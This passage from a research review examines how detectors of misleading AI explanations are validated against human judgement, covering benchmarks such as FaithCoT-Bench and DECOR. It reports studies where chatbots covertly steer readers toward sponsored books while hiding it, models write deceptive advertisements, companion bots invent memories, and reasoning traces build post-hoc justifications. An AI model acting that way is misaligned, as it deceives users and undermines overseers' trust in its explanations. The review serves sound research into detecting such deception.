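Keeping the solver's answer is also risky when that answer is wrong, as it was on 43 per cent of the problems. In the theory behind the game, the translator's objective is then the same as its sneaky counterpart's, which is to convince the verifier of a false answer. Kim and Lee's training reward penalizes convincing text in these cases, but it penalizes unconvincing text more. Training therefore does little to make the translator's text cast doubt on a wrong answer, and the system depends on the verifier to catch the error.

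The translator's proofs became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more accurately.

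## Testing detectors against human judgement

To test a detector of misleading explanations, researchers need explanations that they already know to be misleading or sound. Readers cannot reliably identify the misleading ones, because someone persuaded by an explanation to accept a false answer will call that explanation sound.

### What misled readers report

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how often people notice that an AI is steering them. They asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book to keep, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some used a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot powered by one of five leading models.

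| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | about 12% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% |

(The figure of 12 per cent follows from two others that the paper gives for the search page.)

Readers chose sponsored books almost twice as often with the covert chatbot as with the search page, yet the chatbot would look hardly worse if judged by their reports. Salvi and colleagues could measure the effect because they had picked the sponsored books at random, so readers had no other reason to prefer them. But they can't tell which readers the chatbot swayed, since about a fifth would have chosen a sponsored book by chance.

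The people who noticed a bias were usually right about it. With the openly persuasive chatbot, about 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. The low detection rate therefore came mostly from people who noticed no bias.

People can also change their behaviour without complaining more. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways to protect people from manipulative tactics in chatbot conversations. One intervention made people comply less often, but they did not flag more tactics or report greater awareness of them. In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted AI more complied more (a correlation of 0.22) and reported less awareness (−0.33). The researchers measured trust after the conversation, so the conversation may have influenced it. But if the pattern is real, the people most affected by manipulation are the least likely to report it.

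### Three standards

Researchers therefore use other standards, each of which can validate a different claim: labels from experts who know the truth, readers' decisions scored against known answers, and readers' ratings of trust.

An expert can check an explanation against the answer key, the source document or a log of the system's actions. Researchers can use the resulting labels to test how well a detector finds false statements, contradictions or missing facts, but the labels don't show whether an ordinary reader would believe the explanation.

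The expert needs the evidence because reading the text closely may not be enough. *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) describes a study in which nine people, given a reference answer, read transcripts of 29 sessions and judged whether an AI system had done what it was supposed to do. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.13. The majority missed every session in which the system had actually completed the task. Only a tenth rater, who could also read the log of the system's actions, came close to the true rate. One rater is weak evidence that the log helps, but the other nine clearly could not have supplied reliable labels.

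Readers' decisions can validate claims about how explanations affect people. If readers accept more wrong answers with an explanation than without it, and no more right ones, the explanation has misled them about the answers, even if they don't notice. But readers' decisions can't validate a test of faithfulness, because unfaithful explanations can also lead to good decisions.

Labelling a single explanation this way also takes many people. Suppose one group sees a wrong answer alone, another sees it with its explanation, and about half of each group accepts the answer. With 30 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 13 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes 200 people in each group. Most studies therefore report averages over many explanations, which a developer cannot use to check a detector's individual judgements.

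Trust ratings are easier to collect, but they only validate claims about trust. In the study by Park and colleagues, for example, confident wording led readers to report fewer errors but hardly changed their trust ratings. A detector that matched those ratings would have treated the wording as harmless. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites an earlier experiment in which people who saw one response at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones. Ratings are more informative when researchers compare them between right and wrong answers, but even then they don't show what a reader would do.

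### How experts labelled reasoning traces

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest effort to label individual reasoning traces as faithful or unfaithful. Its more than 1,000 usable traces come from four models answering 378 questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine.

Two experts in language model reasoning labelled them in three rounds:

1. Each expert separately judged whether a trace was faithful and how confident they were. For an unfaithful trace, they also recorded the reason and the steps at fault.
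2. They discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and tried to persuade each other.
3. They checked each other's labels against a refined list of reasons and discarded any case they could not settle.

The final labels include more than 300 unfaithful traces. In about 42 per cent of them, the experts thought the model had settled on an answer and then built a justification for it. In about 58 per cent, they thought the steps did not properly connect to the question or the answer. The most common single fault was a skipped step.

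The experts' final agreement was very high, with kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. But Shen and colleagues report these values after describing the discussions and the removal of unsettled cases, both of which raise agreement. The values are therefore weak evidence that two other experts, working separately, would give the same labels. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) cites research in which ignoring disagreement between annotators made classifiers look much better than they were.

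A more basic problem is that the experts could not see how the models reached their answers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and use visible faults in the text as a substitute. They told the experts that a trace with factual errors could still be faithful, but a trace that looks badly argued can also be faithful to what the model did.

In one trace, a model answered a question about what the word "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word came from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it was not an abbreviation, and gave the correct answer. The experts labelled the trace unfaithful on the grounds that the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. The published steps contain no obvious reversal, and nothing in them shows that the model reached its answer another way.

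### What the detectors' scores mean

Shen and colleagues compared 11 methods with the experts' labels. They mainly used the F1 score, which combines precision (how many flags are right) with recall (how many unfaithful traces the detector catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table averages the published scores over the four models and four subjects.

| Method | How it detects unfaithfulness | Average F1 | Range |
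|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.47 |
| Removing steps | Deletes steps and checks whether the answer changes | 0.36 | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts wrong steps and checks whether the answer changes | 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.67 |
| Step-Judge | A model looks for errors in each step | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.72 |
| Faithful-Judge | A model judges the whole trace for faithfulness | 0.62 | 0.42 to 0.79 |

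The judge models did best, probably partly because the published prompt for judging faithfulness describes the same visible faults that the experts looked for. A judge can match the experts by applying the same rules, even if those rules don't identify the traces that misrepresent the model's reasoning.

F1 also depends heavily on the share of traces that are unfaithful. If that share is p, a program that flags every trace has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). That is 0.67 when half of the traces are unfaithful and 0.10 when 5 per cent are.

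A useless detector can therefore still have a good F1. Answer tracing, for example, tracks how the model's probability for its answer changes during the trace. On Llama 3.1's biomedical traces, its F1 was 0.76, among the best in the study, but its kappa with the experts was only 0.05, close to the 0 expected by chance.

F1 depends on how common unfaithful traces are, which complicates the claim by Shen and colleagues that stronger models' unfaithful traces are harder to detect. On the algebra questions, Faithful-Judge's F1 was 0.68 and 0.73 for the two weaker models and 0.55 and 0.42 for the two stronger ones. The F1 for random guessing also fell, from about 0.4 to 0.1, because the stronger models had fewer unfaithful traces to find. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell less, from about 0.65 to 0.45. On the logic questions, kappa was highest for GPT-4o mini, one of the stronger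 models.

### Detecting wrong answers instead

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) reanalysed the experts' labels and found that the labels were closely related to whether the answer was right. Of 340 traces labelled unfaithful, 233 (69 per cent) led to wrong answers. The experts labelled about 45 per cent of the traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 14 per cent of those with right answers.

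A detector could score fairly well on this material just by spotting wrong answers. On a subset of 633 traces, labelling a trace unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696. None of the automatic metrics did better. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, reached 0.782 on the full set without seeing the correct answers.

The researchers then looked at right and wrong answers separately, so that a detector could not score well just by spotting errors. The judge's AUROC was 0.830 among right answers and 0.679 among wrong ones. Among wrong answers, none of the automatic metrics was detectably better than chance. A developer who saw only the overall score would not know that the detector was weakest on wrong answers, which are the most likely to do harm.

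One metric tended to rate the traces that experts called faithful as less faithful than the others (AUROC 0.349). It removes each step of a trace in turn and measures how much the model's probability for its answer changes, on the theory that a faithful trace contains steps the answer depends on. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem itself can recover the answer when a step is missing, while a model that is justifying an answer it got elsewhere needs every step.

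That is plausible, but the labels could also be wrong. Angdembay and colleagues think the experts probably knew which answers were right, and a wrong answer may have made them more suspicious of the reasoning behind it. The metric also pointed the wrong way in a test that did not depend on the experts, which used traces where the researchers had changed the answer with a hint. However, the ordinary traces in that test came from problems the model had already solved without help, so the test favoured the same explanation.

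The benchmark's documentation had also swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, an error its maintainers corrected in July 2026. In the original paper's counts, the share of unfaithful traces with wrong answers is 52 per cent, not 69. The two analyses may have used different versions of the data, but anyone who tests a detector on the benchmark should check the labels first.

### Labels that compare a response with known facts

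Experts can judge a response more reliably when they can compare it with the facts that the model received. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) used 600 scenarios that put a model under pressure to deceive, with 120 each from the economy, healthcare, education, social life and entertainment. In one, a new private college wants an advertisement but has neither strong job placement rates nor elite partnerships. Anyone who reads the scenario can see whether the advertisement hides these weaknesses.

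DeepSeek-R1 generated its thinking and a response for every scenario. Two experts separately labelled both texts deceptive or honest, looking for invented facts, concealed facts and vague wording that disguised a problem. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.87 for the thinking and 0.84 for the responses. They disagreed on 86 of 1,200 labels and settled those by discussion. The kappas measure agreement before that discussion, so they are better evidence of reliability than the final agreement in *FaithCoT-Bench*.

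Agreement was much lower for responses about education, with a kappa of 0.55. Education accounted for about 26 of the 49 disagreements over responses. The experts found it hard to tell deliberate vagueness from the simplification that teaching requires.

The detector, also called DECOR, uses a language model to split the scenario into separate facts. It gives each fact a weight from 1 to 3 (decisive) and scores how far the response omits it, falsifies it, avoids it or obscures it. Each of these four scores runs from 0 to 1, and m is their average for one fact. The overall score is

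deception score = Σ (weight × m) / Σ weight

Suppose a response treats a background fact of weight 1 fairly (m = 0), slightly obscures a supporting fact of weight 2 (m = 0.25) and badly distorts a decisive fact of weight 3 (m = 0.75). The score is (0 + 0.5 + 2.25) / 6, or about 0.46. Unlike a single verdict, this calculation shows a reviewer which facts raised the score.

With GPT-4o as the underlying model, DECOR's AUROC for responses was 0.935, compared with 0.899 for asking GPT-4o directly whether the response was deceptive. The best alternative method reached 0.931, so DECOR's lead was tiny. DECOR did worst on education, at 0.891. The experts also disagreed most there, so some of its apparent errors may come from doubtful labels.

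These scores don't show that DECOR would protect the person talking to the model. In many scenarios, that person already knows the truth and wants help deceiving someone else. A publicist who asks for a tweet about a celebrity's invented illness is not misled by the tweet, though its readers may be. DECOR also needs the facts in advance, which someone asking a chatbot a medical question does not have. On 47 longer conversations, its AUROC fell to 0.654.

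### How the target changes the comparison

Researchers often create test material by instructing a model to misbehave. They can then label each reply by the instruction the model received, which Shin calls exposure, or by whether the behaviour appeared in the text, which Shin calls manifestation. The difference matters for deceptive explanations too, because a model told to mislead may refuse or do it so badly that the text is harmless.

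Shin compared two detectors on 720 replies from companion chatbots. Half came from models told to flatter the user, encourage dependence or invent memories, and the other half from models told to be honest. Another language model judged that the requested behaviour appeared in only 61 per cent of the replies that were supposed to show it.

One detector was a classifier that reads the internal activity of a small model built for auditing, and the other was a leading commercial model acting as a judge. Shin first compared the classifier's graded score with the judge's yes-or-no verdict, then compared the two again with both producing the same kind of output.

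| Output compared | Target | Auditor (AUROC) | Judge (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's score, judge's verdict | Exposure | 0.804 | 0.718 |
| | Manifestation | 0.690 | 0.811 |
| Both give scores | Exposure | 0.804 | 0.834 |
| | Manifestation | 0.690 | 0.958 |
| Both give verdicts | Exposure | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| | Manifestation | 0.660 | 0.811 |

In the original comparison, the auditor performed better on exposure and the judge on manifestation, so either could have seemed the better detector in a paper that reported only one target.

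The output format also mattered. A yes-or-no verdict gives many replies the same score, which discards any differences in confidence. When both detectors gave the same kind of output, they did not differ significantly on exposure, but the judge still performed clearly better on manifestation. Switching between these two targets changed the gap between the detectors by about 0.17 to 0.24 in every format.

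The judge's lead on manifestation may be inflated because the labels came from another language model, which may miss the same things the judge does. Shin says people need to check a sample of the labels. Neither target measures whether the reply misled anyone, which requires a test with readers.

### Judges that agree for different reasons

A judge model can match human verdicts for reasons that will fail on other material. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judge models' reasons with those of human experts. They took cases where an expert had chosen the better of two responses, and used GPT-5 to divide the expert's explanation into separate points. A judge model then chose a response and listed its reasons. Another model matched the two lists, counting each reason at most once.

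The resulting score, rationale consistency, is the average share of the expert's points that the judge also made:

rationale consistency = average of (total match score / number of expert points)

In one case, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. The expert preferred response B, partly because response A was too long and never named the game. The models o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3's explanation compared the lengths, mentioned the missing name and matched three of the expert's four points. o3-mini's explanation matched none of them and instead cited B's emojis and heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

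o3-mini apparently accepted the heading without checking it. The heading happened to be true, but a misleading response could put the same heading above advertisements that were too long. Across the full test, o3-mini agreed with the experts' choices about as often as o3 did, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on consistency.

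A low score does not prove that a judge reasoned badly, since it may have found good reasons that the expert left out. The judge's list is also its own explanation of its verdict and may not be faithful, so o3-mini could have checked the length without mentioning it. Wang and colleagues describe right verdicts with the wrong reasons as "deceptive alignment", but the test does not show that the judge misled anyone in pursuit of a goal. Matching human verdicts on one set of texts is weak evidence that a judge will still match them when the superficial cues point the other way.

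### A misleadingness score without readers

Some automatic scores have names that suggest a test with readers when there was none. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained small models to label news claims real or fake and give reasons. They then had a large language model score the reasons from 1 to 5 for "misleadingness", which they define as how well the reasons agree with the claim's true label. They did not test what people believed after reading the reasons.

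The score therefore mostly measures whether the model reached the right verdict. Across seven models, the published misleadingness scores correlate with accuracy at −0.82 on one set of claims and −0.96 on another. Seven models are few, and one very inaccurate model contributes much of the correlation, but we would expect this pattern from how the score is defined.

A score based on whether an explanation agrees with the true label could rank explanations in the wrong order. A model might correctly label a claim fake but cite a source that doesn't exist, and its explanation could still score well. Another model might reach the wrong verdict but show the weak step in its argument, which would help a reader catch the error. Its explanation would count as misleading by definition.

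### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that works well on a balanced test can raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of misleading explanations (its sensitivity) and passes 90 per cent of sound ones (its specificity). If 50 of every 1,000 explanations are misleading, the detector catches 45 of them but also flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or about 32 per cent, are correct.

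The general formula, where the base rate is the share of explanations that mislead, is

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

| Explanations that mislead | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

In *DECOR*'s test set, 47 per cent of the responses were deceptive. If a detector with these error rates were used there, 89 per cent of its alarms would be correct, but that figure is a poor guide to how many false alarms users would see if deception were rare. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it cannot be used to detect this problem.

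The same detector would need a specificity of about 99.5 per cent for nine in ten of its alarms to be right at a base rate of 5 per cent. A less specific detector can still be useful for choosing which explanations to examine. The one in the example flags 140 of 1,000 explanations and misses only 5 misleading ones. But if it put a warning beside every explanation it flagged, two-thirds of the warnings would be wrong, and users might learn to ignore them.

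Researchers seldom know the base rate of misleading explanations in real use, and it varies with the questions people ask. They can estimate it by having experts check a random sample of explanations, including ones the detector passed. Checking only the flagged ones would show how many flags are correct but not how many misleading explanations the detector misses.

### What a sound test needs

A test should include both right and wrong answers, because a reader or detector that rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test with only wrong ones. Reporting the results for right and wrong answers separately matters more than the proportion of each. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) made about 30 per cent of its AI answers wrong and recorded accuracy, acceptance and trust separately. It gave some people an AI explanation and others the original article or three relevant passages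 from it, to compare explanations with the evidence itself.

If people accept 60 per cent of wrong answers that come with explanations, the explanations may have misled them, or the answers may have been easy to believe. A condition in which people see the same answers without explanations shows how many they would have accepted anyway.

The explanations should also be a fair sample of the system's output, because a detector may perform differently on the most convincing texts than on typical ones.

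Readers in the test should resemble the system's users in what they know and what they can check. When a doctor and a patient read the same explanation of a diagnosis, the doctor may find a mistake that the patient misses. Readers should also have a realistic amount of time and face realistic consequences for being wrong.

A test needs enough different explanations, because adding readers doesn't make up for having too few. If acceptance rates vary between explanations with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average over eight explanations has a standard error of at least 7 points, however many people take part. With 100 explanations, that minimum falls to 2 points.

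The table compares the main designs with these requirements. For the two studies based on expert labels, a condition without explanations does not apply.

| Study | Right and wrong answers | Condition without explanations | Selection of texts | Readers | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | No | Least convincing removed | 205 people | 40 each |
| Park and colleagues | Both kinds of verdict | No | Errors planted | 800 people | 1 each |
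| *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* | Yes | Yes | Four questions fixed, four random | 125 high school graduates | 8 each |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Balanced by correctness and first judgement | 19 students | 40 in total |
| Cai and colleagues (JUPE) | Yes | Yes | Ordinary and persuasive versions | 14 models, no people | 180 main questions |
| Asad and colleagues, paired comparison | Deceptive answers only | No | Pairs of deceptive answers | Students | 51 comparisons |
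| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Does not apply | Unsettled cases removed | 2 experts | Over 1,000 traces |
| *DECOR* | Deceptive and honest responses | Does not apply | One model's responses | 2 experts | 600 scenarios |

The false-trust study comes closest to covering the full list, though it was too small to rank the displays. Like many chatbot users, its readers mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Everyone judged the same four questions, so differences between the displays on those four could not come from the choice of questions.

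JUPE has more questions. Its judge models never saw the correct answer, and the researchers shuffled the order of the four ratings so that a preference for one position would not affect the results. But it had no human readers, so it can only show what misleads judge models.

Two of the studies partly connect an automatic measure with human readers. But Zhu and colleagues give little evidence that the same explanations mislead both models and people, and Asad and colleagues showed their students no honest answers.

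A direct test would run a detector on a random sample of explanations and show the same answers to two groups of users, one with the explanations and one without. Researchers would then check whether flagged explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers more than unflagged ones did. They could compare averages for flagged and unflagged explanations to avoid recruiting hundreds of people for each explanation, but this would not show whether each individual flag was correct.
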